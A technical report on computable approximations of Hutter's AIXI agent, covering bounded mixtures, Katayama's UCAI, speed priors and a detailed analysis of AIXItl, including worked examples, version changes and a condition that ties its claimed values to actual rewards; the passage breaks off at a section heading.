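Hutter's example is chess. The result implies that the universal agent, given 2^l times as much computation, plays at least as well as any program that searches all continuations within the original time. If a position allows about 30 moves, looking four moves ahead for each side means searching 30^8, or about 6.6 · 10^11, lines of play. A brute-force player with a reasonable amount of time can't look far enough ahead and plays very poorly. Good chess programs discard most lines early and estimate who is winning long before the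 game ends, and the theorem does not guarantee that the agent plays as well as they do. Hutter concludes that the agent would be practically useless even if the factor 2^l did not matter.

No policy has a higher value under ξ_tl than this agent, because the agent maximises that value exactly. But the search takes so much computation that someone with a fixed amount of computing time would have to shorten the horizon until the search fits, and a clever program could use the same time far better.

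The approach works better for prediction than for action. When the agent only has to predict the next bit, the horizon is one cycle and there are two actions and two percepts, so planning takes almost no computation. The comparison class then includes all prediction algorithms of at most l bits and t/2 steps that start afresh in each cycle. This restriction matters to Hutter, who doubts that any practically interesting AI system works without reusing its earlier computations.

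### Confusion with AIXItl

Many short descriptions, including forum wiki entries, present the agent with bounded environment models as AIXItl. Hutter's AIXItl bounds policies instead. Both constructions appear in the chapter "Time-Bounded AIXI Model" of his 2003 paper, and the bounded mixture comes first, which may explain the confusion.

| | Bounded mixture | AIXItl |
|---|---|---|
| What l and t limit | models of the environment | policies |
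| How the agent chooses | weighted vote over models, then brute-force planning | best vote among policies that estimate their own value |
| Environments considered | those with a model within the bounds | all computable environments, through ξ |
| Time per cycle | (actions · percepts)^horizon · 2^l · t | 2^l · t |

The planning factor disappears in AIXItl because each policy does its own planning within its t steps. For example, a chess program that discards bad lines early is one of the candidate policies. But AIXItl must determine which policy to trust, a problem that does not arise when a fixed formula does all the planning.

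### UCAI: models that always halt

Any fixed limits l and t exclude some environments. Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, removes both limits and still obtains a computable agent, which he calls Unlimited Computable AI (UCAI). He identifies three obstacles to computing AIXI's choice: environment programs may loop forever, there are infinitely many, and the values to compare are real numbers with infinitely many digits.

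UCAI avoids infinite loops by using a programming language in which every program halts. Many typed lambda calculi, which are small languages for defining functions, have this property. A common rule lets a function call itself only on a smaller part of its input, such as a list without its first element, so the calls must end. A program can be any length and can run for any finite number of steps.

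UCAI can then handle the infinite sum by running the programs one after another and tracking how much weight remains. Suppose that it has covered 99 per cent of the weight, that rewards are scaled so that their total up to the horizon stays below 1, and that the scores so far are 0.30 for left and 0.25 for right. The remaining programs can add at most 0.01 to either score, so UCAI can choose left without running them. This reasoning doesn't work for ξ because of the halting problem.

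To handle real numbers, Katayama computes each value as a stream of digits, starting with the most significant, and allows the digits −1, 0 and 1. With ordinary binary digits, the first digit of a sum could remain undecided forever. For example, 0.010101… and 0.001010… add up to exactly one half if both patterns continue forever, but a later deviation could push the sum slightly above or below one half. With −1 available, the computation can commit to a first digit of 1 and correct it with a −1 further on if the sum turns out smaller.

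His first theorem states that, for any computable prior over programs in a halting language, one can compute the value of every action to any precision. This is stronger than limit computability because each digit is final once it appears. The theorem also covers negative rewards, because every program always returns exactly one percept, so adding the same number to all rewards raises the values of all actions equally and does not change the agent's choice.

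Choosing the best action is still a problem if two actions have exactly the same value, because comparing two identical streams of digits never ends. The second theorem removes ties by changing the prior slightly. Each program q gets the weight

2^(−ℓ(q)) · (1 − δ · d(q))

where d(q) is a random number between 0 and 1 with infinitely many digits, drawn separately for each program, and δ is tiny, for instance 2^−64. If the language has an if-then construct and all rewards are positive, the whole choice is computable with probability 1.

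For each action b, the proof uses an environment that reproduces the history so far and then gives the highest reward in every cycle if the agent takes b now, and the lowest reward in every cycle otherwise. This environment's random weight therefore counts more towards the value of b than towards the value of any other action. The values of b and another action can be equal only if the weight equals one particular number, which has probability zero. There are only countably many finite histories, so with probability 1 no tie occurs after any of them.

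Katayama's published proof mistakenly moves the maxima over later actions in front of the sums over percepts, as if the agent had to choose all its later actions in advance rather than react to what it sees. The argument still works if one compares whole policies instead. Only finitely many policies differ within the horizon, and the special environment's rewards don't depend on later actions, so each pair of policies that start with different actions still ties with probability zero.

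### Is UCAI more powerful than AIXItl?

Katayama claims that UCAI is more powerful because halting languages can simulate Turing machines with any time limit and because UCAI has no limit on program length. Both are good reasons to prefer UCAI's class of environments to the bounded mixture's. UCAI covers the environments for all values of l and t.

The claim fails as a comparison with AIXItl. Katayama describes AIXItl as an agent with 2^l candidate environment programs that each stop after t steps, so he compares UCAI with the bounded mixture. But Hutter's AIXItl judges its policies by their value under the full ξ, which includes every computable environment, and UCAI's class is smaller. For example, a language in which every program halts cannot express its own interpreter, so it always leaves out some computable environments. Katayama replies in effect that the missing environments don't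 matter, because the real world can simulate a Turing machine without having to complete an unlimited computation between an action and the next percept. An environment that runs one step of the machine per cycle needs only simple programs.

The more serious weakness is that neither theorem limits the number of steps UCAI takes to choose an action. A program that always halts may still take longer than the age of the universe, and UCAI has to run programs for every branch of the same planning tree as before. Near-ties take especially long to resolve. If two actions would tie under the original weights, the random changes separate their values by at most 2^−64, so UCAI must compute both values to at least 64 binary digits, which may require running an enormous number of long programs.

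Katayama argues that UCAI would often skip the longer programs because the shorter ones already determine which action is best, but he concedes that the time saved is unpredictable. For cases with a deadline, he proposes choosing at random among the actions that are still tied on the digits computed so far. That makes UCAI usable in principle, but the theorem on exact choice no longer applies, and the paper gives no bound on how much reward the agent loses.

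### The speed prior: penalising slow programs

A compromise between a hard time limit and no limit is to let a program's weight shrink as its running time grows. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a speed prior in 2002 for predicting a sequence of bits, without actions. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, bases it on the assumption that a machine with limited resources generates the data deterministically, so outputs that are hard to compute should be rare. He postulates that the strings no program can compute within time t have a total probability of at most a constant divided by t.

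The speed prior assigns each string the probability that a machine running a random program on a random time budget produces output starting with that string. When the budget runs out, the machine tosses a coin and either doubles the budget or stops. When it needs another bit of its program, it chooses the bit with a coin toss and halves the budget. Each program bit therefore halves the probability once for guessing the bit and again for restoring the budget. Each doubling of the running time also halves the probability.

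Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved the first general results on how well speed priors predict and how long they take to compute. They write Schmidhuber's prior as S_Fast and introduce a variant, S_Kt, that penalises length only once:

S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

Both sums cover all programs p that print x, t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to do so, and ≈ means equal up to a constant factor. S_Kt is named after Levin's Kt. The 20-bit program with a million steps and the 30-bit program with a thousand steps, both with a Kt of about 40, each contribute about 2^−40 under S_Kt. Under S_Fast, they contribute about 2^−60 and 2^−70, so the shorter program gets about a thousand times more weight. A bounded mixture with t = 10,000 would exclude the shorter program.

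### How well speed priors predict

For S_Kt, the guarantee covers every probability distribution μ that some program can estimate, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows at most like a fixed power of the sequence's length. Let L be the expected total loss after n bits of a predictor that knows μ, where each prediction loses between 0 and 1. A predictor based on S_Kt then loses at most

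L + 2D + 2√(L · D), with D = O(log n)

The proof again rests on dominance. A slow program loses weight as the sequence grows, so S_Kt(x) is at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial, rather than at least a constant times μ(x) as in the bounded mixture. The logarithm of a polynomial grows like log n, which gives D. In the worst case, the extra loss is on the order of √(n · log n), so the loss per bit from this excess tends to zero. If the sequence is deterministic, the predictor makes on the order of log n errors.

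S_Fast has the same logarithmic bound on deterministic sequences, but the proof doesn't work for random ones. Because S_Fast penalizes length twice, Filan and colleagues can only show that S_Fast(x) is at least μ(x)² divided by a polynomial. For a sequence of n fair coin flips, μ(x) is 2^−n, and squaring it adds n bits to the bound on the loss, so they get only the trivial bound that the loss grows at most in proportion to n. They suspect that the stronger bound is false for S_Fast, but they don't prove it.

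### How long speed priors take to compute

S_Kt is the better predictor, but it is harder to compute than S_Fast. Either prior can be approximated by running the SEARCH schedule from Levin search for k phases and adding up the contributions found. For S_Fast, the missing contributions total at most 2^−k. For S_Kt, Filan and colleagues can only bound them by 2/(k + 1), because there could be 2^(k+1) programs of k + 1 bits that each take just k + 1 steps, which together would contribute 1/(k + 1). Since k phases take roughly k · 2^k steps, this weaker bound leads to a much larger bound on computation time. For a 20-bit string, ignoring constants and polynomial factors, the time bounds are about 2^40 steps for S_Fast and 2^(2^20), or more than 2^1,000,000, for S_Kt.

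| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss, deterministic sequence computable in polynomial time | O(log n) | O(log n) |
| Extra loss, random sequence estimable in polynomial time | no useful bound known | O(√(n · log n)) |
| Upper bound on time, any string | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Upper bound on time, along a sequence computable in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |

Neither prior is computable in polynomial time on all strings, even approximately. If one were, a program could use it to generate a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the prior assigns lower probability. That sequence would be computable in polynomial time, so the predictor should make only about log n errors on it, but it would be wrong on every bit, which is a contradiction.

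Hard cut-offs, unlike the gradual penalty in S_Kt, give a usable bound on the predictor's running time. Filan and colleagues compare S_Kt with a method that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. Its user fixes a polynomial limit on the models' running time and a logarithmic limit on how much of their code they read. For any such limits, Vovk constructs a predictor that handles every model within them and itself runs in polynomial time. The guarantee excludes models that need even a slightly higher polynomial, whereas S_Kt covers all polynomials without requiring the user to choose one.

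*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* suggests using the speed prior to scale AIXI down to a computable agent. The loss bounds apply to predicting a sequence that the predictor cannot influence, so they do not show that such an agent would collect much reward. If the agent plans with AIXI's formula, it must also still evaluate 2^60 futures in the example with 4 actions, 16 percepts and a horizon of 10. Changing the weights of the models can't reduce this number, but AIXItl avoids evaluating all these futures by searching among policies directly.

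## AIXItl: choosing among programs that prove their own estimates

AIXItl runs many short programs side by side and, in each cycle, follows the action that one of them proposes. With l = 20, it chooses among proposals from up to about a million programs. Levin search could check answers, but AIXItl cannot tell from an action alone whether it is good. It therefore needs a new rating for each program in every cycle.

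### Why the true rating is out of reach

The natural rating is a program's value under ξ. Write h for the history a₁e₁…aₖ₋₁eₖ₋₁ before cycle k. Hutter defines the value of a policy p after h as

V(p, h) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · (rₖ + … + rₘ), over all environment programs q consistent with h

The rewards here are those q gives if p chooses every action from cycle k onwards. A reward that q never prints counts as zero. If the agent could compute V(p, h) for every candidate p, it would follow the candidate with the highest value. But computing this sum exactly faces the same obstacle as computing AIXI's action. A computable mixture could replace ξ, but Hutter calls the resulting approximation crude for an agent that can use only about 2^l · t steps.

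As with ξ, a computer can still approximate V(p, h) from below, and the construction depends on this. The computer adds each weighted reward as soon as an environment program prints it. Since rewards are never negative, the total never falls.

This is also why the formula doesn't divide by ξ(h), the total weight of the environment programs that fit the history. A commenter on the forum post *new intro textbook on aixi* notes that the conditional probabilities of the universal distribution are not lower semicomputable. Suppose the computer has found programs with a total weight of 5/32 that fit the history, and they contribute 3/32 to the sum, so the quotient is 0.6. If another program with a weight of 1/32 also fits the history but gives no reward, the quotient drops to 0.5. The estimate of 0.6 was therefore too high, but 3/32 is still a valid lower bound on the undivided sum.

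### Claimed values and valid approximations

In cycle k, each of Hutter's candidate programs outputs an action and an estimate wₖ of its own value. AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest estimate, a rule Hutter calls "best vote".

On its own, this rule would be useless. A program of a few dozen bits could always go left and print a claim of 10^100, and it would win every cycle. Hutter therefore admits only programs that never overrate themselves. He calls a program p a valid approximation, written VA(p), if

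for every cycle k and every history h: wₖ ≤ V(p, h)

AIXItl admits a program p only if it has a formal proof of VA(p). It searches for these proofs in advance by enumeration, much as process A does in Hutter's algorithm M, so the programs don't have to supply them.

The definition sets only an upper limit on claims, and there is hardly any alternative. A computer can confirm that a claim is below the true value after a given history by adding up rewards until the total exceeds the claim. It can't similarly show that a claim is too high, because environment programs that haven't printed anything yet may still add to the total.

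The simplest valid approximation always outputs an estimate of 0. A more useful one contains a model of the environment. Suppose a program includes a 20-bit environment program q that has reproduced the whole history, and that the policy would collect 5 more units of reward in q. The program can then output 5 · 2^−20 as its estimate. This estimate is valid because q alone contributes that much to V(p, h) and no other environment program can reduce the total. If q ever fails to match the history, the program outputs an estimate of 0.

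Proofs can also justify claims that no quick calculation could. Hutter's example is a task such as computing the digits of π, for which a short program may be slow and a fast one may be long. Suppose the environment has a slow description of 30 bits and a fast one of 60 bits. A policy has time to run only the fast one, which by itself would justify a claim of only 2^−60 per unit of reward. If a proof shows that the two programs always give the same output, the policy can run the fast program and claim 2^−30 per unit, about a billion times as much. The bounded mixture would exclude the slow program, and a speed prior would penalise it.

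Hutter also considers a special case of the general method, in which programs check their claims while they run. In every cycle, such a program tries to establish that its current claim is not too high, and it prints 0 if it fails. To prove VA(p) for such a program, one only has to show from its code that it always performs the check.

### Why valid claims can approach the optimal value

Hutter argues that even when the candidates are restricted to valid approximations, their estimates can come arbitrarily close to the optimal value V_max(h), the highest V(p, h) of any policy. There is a sequence of valid approximations p₁, p₂, p₃, … for which the estimate of pᵢ approaches V_max(h) as i grows.

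The program pᵢ uses a reduced mixture that contains only environment programs of at most i bits and counts only the percepts they print within their first i steps. This mixture is finite, so pᵢ can compute it. In each cycle, pᵢ works through all futures up to cycle m, takes the action with the highest value under the reduced mixture, and outputs that value as its estimate.

The claim never exceeds V(pᵢ, h). In later cycles, pᵢ repeats the same calculation with the same reduced mixture, so it carries out the plan behind its claim, and the claim equals the value of pᵢ under that mixture. The full mixture ξ only adds nonnegative terms, so V(pᵢ, h) is at least as high as the claim. As i grows, every environment program and every percept that it prints eventually enters the reduced mixture, so the claims converge to V_max(h).

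In Hutter's own sketch, pᵢ instead runs the approximation of the optimal value for i steps in each cycle and then prints whatever it has found. But pᵢ may get less far in a later cycle and abandon the plan on which it based an earlier claim, so it could collect less than it claimed. Using the same reduced mixture in all cycles prevents this.

The claim made by a given pᵢ may be close to the optimal value in one cycle and far below it in another. Hutter points out that this doesn't matter, because AIXItl can follow a different program in each cycle. The programs pᵢ are very slow, since they search the same planning tree as the bounded mixture. They show only that good valid claims exist, and AIXItl is meant to benefit from faster programs that reach similar claims.

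### Incremental programs and unfamiliar histories

The candidates have to work incrementally, keeping their work tapes from one cycle to the next. A program that started afresh in every cycle would have to reread the whole history, and with t = 1,000 steps per cycle, it would no longer have time to do so after a thousand cycles. A chess program likewise benefits from keeping the lines of play it has already examined.

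Because AIXItl follows different programs in different cycles, a program will often receive a history that it did not produce. For example, it may propose going left in the first cycle and then receive a history in which the agent went right. Hutter calls a program inconsistent with the history if its proposals differ from the actions the agent took.

AIXItl keeps inconsistent programs because any of them may turn out to be the best one later. Without bounds on length and time, one could ignore them, since for each one, some other program reproduces the actions actually taken so far and behaves identically to it from then on. But that other program may have to store the past actions in its code. With four possible actions, each cycle takes 2 bits, so 50 cycles can add 100 bits and push the program over the length bound l.

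In each cycle, a program prints its claim and its proposed action, and must then read the action the agent actually took as well as the percept that followed. VA(p) covers all histories, including those that p would never have brought about. V(p, h) counts the rewards that follow the actual history h, assuming that p chooses all actions from then on. A program with no method for continuing from an unfamiliar history can always claim 0.

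### The algorithm

The user chooses the length bound l, the time bound t, the proof bound l_P and a formal logical system that can describe Turing machines. This logical system must prove only true statements, or AIXItl could accept programs whose estimates are too high. AIXItl then works in nine steps and carries out the first three only once.

1. Generate all strings of l_P bits and interpret each as a proof. Keep every program p for which one of the strings proves VA(p).
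2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. Modify the remaining programs so that each has at most t steps per cycle. If a program does not print its claim and action in time, stop it, set its claim to 0 and choose an arbitrary action for it.
4. Begin with cycle k = 1.
5. Run all the modified programs on the history, each continuing its computation from the previous cycle.
6. Select the program with the highest claim.
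7. Take the action that this program proposes.
8. Receive the percept from the environment.
9. Increase k by 1 and return to step 5.

In step 3, a claim of 0 is never too high, because rewards are never negative. In step 5, the programs write to an auxiliary tape, so only the selected action reaches the environment.

Hutter compares AIXItl to a person who considers several possible reactions, estimates their consequences as well as time allows, and picks the one with the best estimate. Unlike a person, AIXItl requires proofs of its estimates, finds those proofs by blind search, and tries every short program. Hutter thinks these differences make it slower but don't make its actions worse.

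### Three cycles by hand

The earlier example with two environment programs is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose again that ξ contains only q₁, with weight 1/8, and q₂, with weight 1/32. Going left gives a reward of 1 under both. Going right gives 0 under q₁ and 3 under q₂. The agent acts for three cycles, the real environment is q₁, and three programs have passed the first two steps:

- Program A always goes left and claims its exact value.
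- Program B goes right until a move to the right brings 0, and then goes left. It claims its exact value in the first cycle. Afterwards, it saves time by counting only the next reward.
- Program C always finds the best action and its exact value, but it needs more than t steps to do so.

The table gives each program's estimate, with its true value in brackets where the two differ. For C, the true value is what the program could collect with enough time.

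| Cycle | Claim of A | Claim of B | Claim of C | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15/32 | 17/32 | 0 (17/32) | right, from B | 0 |
| 2 | 8/32 | 4/32 (8/32) | 0 (8/32) | left, from A | 1 |
| 3 | 4/32 | 4/32 | 0 (4/32) | left, from A | 1 |

In the first cycle, A's estimate is the score for starting with left in the earlier example, and B's is the score for starting with right. B's estimate is higher, so the agent goes right. It receives 0, which rules out q₂.

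In the second cycle, only q₁ remains. A and B would both go left twice, which is worth 2 · 1/8 = 8/32. But B counts only the next reward and claims 4/32, so AIXItl follows A. Since A had proposed left in the first cycle, this works only if programs accept histories containing actions they didn't propose. In the third cycle, A and B tie. Both propose left here, but in general AIXItl needs a fixed rule for ties, such as taking the first program in its list.

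The claims shrink from cycle to cycle partly because they are not divided by ξ(h). In the second cycle, ξ(h) is 1/8, so A's claim of 8/32 corresponds to an ordinary expected reward of 2.

The agent collects 2 in total, whereas A alone would have collected 3. Following B was still a reasonable gamble, because if q₂ had been the real environment, B would have won every cycle and the agent would have collected 9. Averaged over both environment programs, best vote achieves 17/32, the highest value possible in this example. But if B had claimed only 14/32 in the first cycle, which would also have been valid, AIXItl would have followed A and gone left in all three cycles.

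### The order relation and the theorem

The optimality theorem compares programs by their claims. Hutter calls p "effectively more or equally intelligent" than p′, written p ⪰ᶜ p′, if

for every cycle k and every history h: wₖ(p) ≥ wₖ(p′)

Many pairs of programs are not comparable in this order, because each program's estimate is higher than the other's after at least one history. A and B are such a pair. If the agent goes right in the first cycle and receives 0, A's estimate in the second cycle is higher than B's. If it receives 3 instead, A's estimate is 2/32 and B's is 3/32.

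The order means little for programs in general, because a program that always claims 10^100 would rank above almost everything. Among valid approximations, a program that makes a high claim has a good policy and can justify it, but a program with an excellent policy that always claims 0 still ranks at the bottom.

The theorem in Hutter is as follows. Let p be any program that prints claims and actions, has at most l bits and uses at most t steps per cycle, and suppose that some proof of VA(p) has at most l_P bits. Then

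AIXItl ⪰ᶜ p

and AIXItl has the following size and running times:

| | Bound |
|---|---|
| Size of the program | O(log(l · t · l_P)) |
| Setup time, spent once | O(l_P² · 2^l_P) |
| Time per cycle | O(2^l · t) |

AIXItl depends on the three bounds but not on p, so nobody needs to know the best program or even whether a good one exists. Hutter omits the proof, remarking that the theorem is easy to see, and each part can be proved in a few lines.

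If shorter proofs are padded to full length, AIXItl checks all proofs of at most l_P bits in step 1, so it finds the proof of VA(p) and keeps p. Step 2 does not remove p, because p has at most l bits. Step 3 does not change p's behaviour, because p always finishes within t steps. AIXItl therefore includes p in its comparison in every cycle and after every history. AIXItl's estimate is the highest among the programs it compares, so it is at least as high as p's.

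The nine steps are the same for all values of the bounds l, t and l_P, so the program's size varies only with the bits needed to write those three numbers. Writing a number n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, so the three together take about log₂(l · t · l_P) bits. For l = 100, t = 10^9 and l_P = 10,000, that is about 50 bits.

Setup involves checking whether each of the 2^l_P strings of l_P bits is a correct proof. As with Hutter's algorithm M, each check takes O(l_P²) steps. Discarding long programs and adding the time limit take little time in comparison.

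AIXItl takes O(2^l · t) steps per cycle, assuming it can simulate another machine with only a constant factor of overhead. It runs about 2^l programs of at most l bits, each for at most t steps. Comparing their claims stays within the same bound because a program can print at most t digits in t steps. The time per cycle does not grow with the length of the history, since each program continues its earlier computation and reads only the latest action and percept.

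The total time over k cycles is therefore on the order of k · 2^l · t plus the setup time, which usually dominates. A proof of VA(p) must specify p, so it is longer than p, typically much longer. Hutter therefore expects l_P to be far greater than l.

Hutter summarises the theorem by saying that if a computable solution to some or all AI problems exists, AIXItl is such a solution. This is stronger than the theorem, which also requires the solution to justify its actions with high claims and to have a short enough proof of validity.

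Hutter's discussion of encryption shows how much AIXItl depends on the factor 2^l. To decrypt a message without the private key, an agent has to find the two prime factors of a public number. AIXItl can do this if l is large enough, because one of the candidate programs then already contains the right factors in its code and can confirm them with one multiplication. For factors of 1,024 bits, this would generally mean running more than 2^1,024 programs in every cycle, which is no better than trying all possible factors. Hutter suggests that AIXItl could, in theory, find the factors once and for all if it had enough time at the start, but the setup phase only searches for proofs about programs and takes no input from the environment, so AIXItl doesn't know the public number at that point.

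### When AIXItl acts like AIXI

As l, t and l_P grow, AIXItl compares more valid approximations, eventually including each program pᵢ. For any fixed history h, the highest estimate therefore approaches V_max(h). If one action is strictly better than the others at that history, AIXItl chooses it once the bounds are large enough.

In the first cycle of the example, going right is worth at most 17/32 and going left at most 15/32. A valid approximation that proposes left can never give an estimate above 15/32. Once any program's estimate exceeds 15/32, the winning program must propose right. In general, AIXItl takes the same action as AIXI once the highest estimate exceeds the value of the second-best action. If several actions tie for best, AIXItl may switch between them as the bounds grow, but it eventually takes only those actions.

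No program can compute, for every history and horizon, how large l, t and l_P must be for AIXItl to match AIXI. If one could, running AIXItl with those bounds would compute optimal actions under ξ, which Leike and Hutter proved impossible. For any particular choice of bounds, AIXItl may do as well as AIXI in one situation and much worse in another, and there is no general way to tell which situation is which.

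### Changes between versions

Hutter published the construction several times, and some details changed. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the April 2000 report, calls the agent AIξ^tl and gives the setup time as O(l_P · 2^l_P). The December 2000 report gives O(l_P² · 2^l_P), which fits the cost of checking a proof line by line. For l_P = 1,000, the correction multiplies the bound by 1,000, but 2^1,000 is already about 10^301. The December report also adds to step 5 of the algorithm that each program continues its previous computation, which the April report leaves out of the algorithm even though it requires incremental programs.

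A more important correction concerns the limit of the claims. The April report states that the claims of p₁, p₂, p₃, … converge to the value of p, without explaining which program p is. The later version states that they converge to the optimal value. AIXItl counts as an approximation of AIXI only if the second statement holds, because claims could also converge to the value of a poor policy.

The value assigned to a timed-out program's claim changed and then changed back. Both reports from 2000 set it to 0, but Hutter's shorter conference paper sets it to −∞. An advantage of −∞ is that a timed-out program wins only if all the others have timed out too. With 0, it can tie with a program that finished and claimed 0, so the agent may take an arbitrary action instead of the one chosen by the program that finished.

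The choice would matter more if rewards could be negative. The website for Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) gives the example of rewarding a chess win with +1 and a loss with −1. A program that is about to lose may then have a negative value, so a claim of 0 would overrate it, while a claim of −∞ never would. But changing the time-out rule alone would not make AIXItl work with such rewards. An environment program that the computer discovers late could reduce the sum, so the approximation would no longer approach the value from below. Adding 1 to every reward would avoid negative numbers, but it could change which action is best under ξ, because some environment programs stop printing percepts after certain actions and the agent would then lose the added reward for all remaining cycles.

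Hutter also became more careful about convergence. The December report states that AIXItl converges to the behaviour of AIXI as l and t grow. The conference paper adds the condition that l_P grows too, which is necessary because a fixed l_P admits only finitely many programs however large l and t become. The fullest version, which Hutter first called *A Gentle Introduction to The Universal Algorithmic Agent AIXI*, dates from January 2003 and appeared as a book chapter in 2007. It sets the claim after a time-out to 0 again. In it, Hutter says only that he expects AIXItl to converge to AIXI "in some sense".

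Chapter 7 of the 2005 book covers computation. The introduction on the book's website describes AIXItl as part of a "preliminary computable AI theory" and again compares it with agents bounded in time and "space", repeating the misleading word from 2000. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) describe their textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, as both a prequel and a sequel to the 2005 book. To approximate AIXI in practice, they use context tree weighting, which efficiently averages over a restricted class of models, and Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of examining all of them.

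## What the AIXItl theorem does and does not guarantee

Hutter concludes from the theorem that AIXItl "can do every job as well as" the best agent within the bounds l and t, apart from the factor 2^l and a huge setup time. He is more exact in an earlier, shorter version of the theorem, which states that AIXItl "has always higher rating" than any program it admits. A program's rating is its own claim about its reward, so the theorem guarantees that AIXItl's claims are high but not that its actual rewards are.

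### High claims and low rewards

The following two-cycle example is original to this report. Suppose only one environment matters, and measure all claims in units of its weight, so they can be read as ordinary rewards. Going right in the first cycle earns 3 and nothing afterwards. Going left in the first cycle earns nothing at first, but in the second cycle going left again earns 10 and going right earns 2.

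Program A goes left twice. Program B goes right in the first cycle, and again in the second if the agent went left in the first. The table gives the values each program claims, with the true value in brackets where it differs from the claim.

| Cycle | Claim of A | Claim of B | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | left, from A | 0 |
| 2 | 0 (10) | 2 | right, from B | 2 |

All four claims are valid, since none exceeds the true value. AIXItl earns 2, whereas A alone would have earned 10 and B alone 3.

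The theorem still holds here, because AIXItl claims 10 in the first cycle and 2 in the second, never less than A or B claims. But its first claim is five times what it goes on to earn. AIXItl can overrate itself even though it admits only programs that never do. The order ⪰ᶜ reflects quality only among valid approximations, and AIXItl need not be one, so we can infer little about its reward from its place at the top of the order.

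A program might behave like A for ordinary reasons, such as giving a cruder estimate to save time or exceeding the time limit in the second cycle.

Time-outs can also make a program's claim too high, even when the proof of VA(p) is correct. AIXItl looks for the proof before it adds the time limit, so the proof is about a program with unlimited time. Suppose that A times out in the second cycle and that AIXItl's arbitrary replacement action is to go right. A then earns only 2, so its first claim of 10 is too high for the time-limited program that AIXItl runs.

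### A condition that closes the gap

In the example, A's claim drops from 10 to 0 although A has received no reward and its prospects are as good as before. We can rule this out by requiring that a program's claim never exceed its expected next reward plus its own next claim. If p takes action a after the history h, the condition is

wₖ(p, h) ≤ Σₑ [ ξ(hae) · r(e) + wₖ₊₁(p, hae) ]

The sum is over all possible percepts e. The history hae is h followed by a and e, r(e) is the reward in e, and ξ(hae) is the total weight of the environment programs that fit this longer history. Since claims are not divided by ξ(h), the next claims can be summed directly. The last cycle m is fixed, and all claims after it are 0. The condition applies to programs with the time limit already built in, so a claim of 0 after a time-out counts as the next claim.

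If every admitted program meets this condition, the agent's value after every history is at least the highest claim. The proof works backwards from the last cycle:

1. After cycle m, the agent's value and all claims are 0, so the statement holds.
2. Suppose that it holds for all histories one cycle longer than h. After h, the agent follows the program p with the highest claim and takes its action a.
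3. The agent's value is its expected next reward plus its value after each possible percept. By step 2, the value after each percept is at least the highest next claim, and so at least p's own next claim.
4. The agent's value is therefore at least the right-hand side of the condition for p, which is at least p's claim.

In the example, A may now claim 10 in the first cycle only if it also claims 10 in the second. In that case the agent goes left twice and earns 10. If A can't support a claim in the second cycle, it must claim 0 in the first, and the agent follows B and earns 3.

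The condition doesn't exclude many useful programs. The programs pᵢ, which plan with the same reduced mixture in every cycle, satisfy it if they finish within t steps. The highest claim can therefore still approach the optimal value as the bounds grow. AIXItl would search for proofs of this condition, which implies VA(p), instead of proofs of VA(p) itself.

The fixed last cycle is essential. If the horizon moved forward by one cycle each time, a program could claim 10 in every cycle, with each claim justified by its next claim of 10. It would always satisfy the condition without ever receiving any reward.

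### Related results in planning and reinforcement learning

Hutter's construction doesn't include such a condition, but planning researchers have long used a similar one. *Speeding Up the Convergence of Value Iteration* (2011) calls an estimate of value "uniformly improvable" if looking one step ahead with the best action never gives a lower value than the estimate. When all programs satisfy the condition above, the highest of their claimed values is uniformly improvable. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) proves that an agent that always takes the best action according to such an estimate does at least as well as the estimate. The theorem is stated for costs rather than rewards, so its inequalities are reversed.

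*Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (2012) presents a planning algorithm for agents that can't observe the full state of their environment. It lists validity and uniform improvability as separate requirements for the algorithm's initial bounds on value, whereas AIXItl requires only validity.

Research on combining several policies is closer to the best vote. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) shows that the highest of the policies' true values is an improvable baseline, and that a policy that improves on this baseline does at least as well as each of the original policies. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) proves a similar bound by comparing the best value now with the next reward plus the best value afterwards. True values satisfy the condition above with equality, so the best vote would be safe if every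 claim were exact.

The guarantee can fail when the values are inexact. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (2024) studies agents that follow whichever policy has the highest value in the current state. Such an agent can do far better than any single policy if it knows the true values, because it can combine the policies' strengths. With only approximate values it may earn much less, and the paper notes that even small errors can be an obstacle.

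Hutter points out a related difficulty. Programs must be able to continue strategies that other programs have started, but a program may steer the environment into a situation that only it can handle. In chess, for example, taking over another player's game halfway through is hard, but replacing a player between games often helps. Hutter therefore expects little trouble in environments made up of independent episodes.

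In the two-cycle example, B takes over a situation it handles badly. But B's claim of 2 is accurate, and AIXItl follows B only because A no longer claims the 10 it could earn. The condition on claims therefore solves the problem even within one long game. Independent episodes also help, because a switch between them doesn't interrupt a plan.

### Good programs that claim too little

Even with this condition, the agent matches only the values that programs claim, and provable claims are often tiny. Suppose a program has a 50-bit model of the environment that fits the history and gives a reward of 1 in each of the next 100 cycles. The model adds 100 · 2^−50, or about 9 · 10^−14, to the program's value. That is enough to rank the program above any that claims 0, however well the other program would do.

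A program can always make a positive claim. For any history, one possible environment stores all percepts so far, replays them whatever the agent does, and then gives the highest reward for going left. If the history takes n bits to write down, this environment takes only slightly more than n bits. A simple program can therefore go left after any history and claim roughly 2^−n, without having learned anything. If AIXItl admits this program, it will never follow one that claims 0.

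A strong chess program might estimate that it has an 80 per cent chance of winning. A valid claim in AIXItl must be a lower bound on a weighted sum over environment programs, so this estimate doesn't qualify. The chess program would have to find environment programs that fit the history, including the opponent's moves, and establish that it beats them. If it does this for only one opponent model of 50 bits, it can claim only 2^−50 times the reward for winning, even if it would beat many other opponents.

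### A game with hashes

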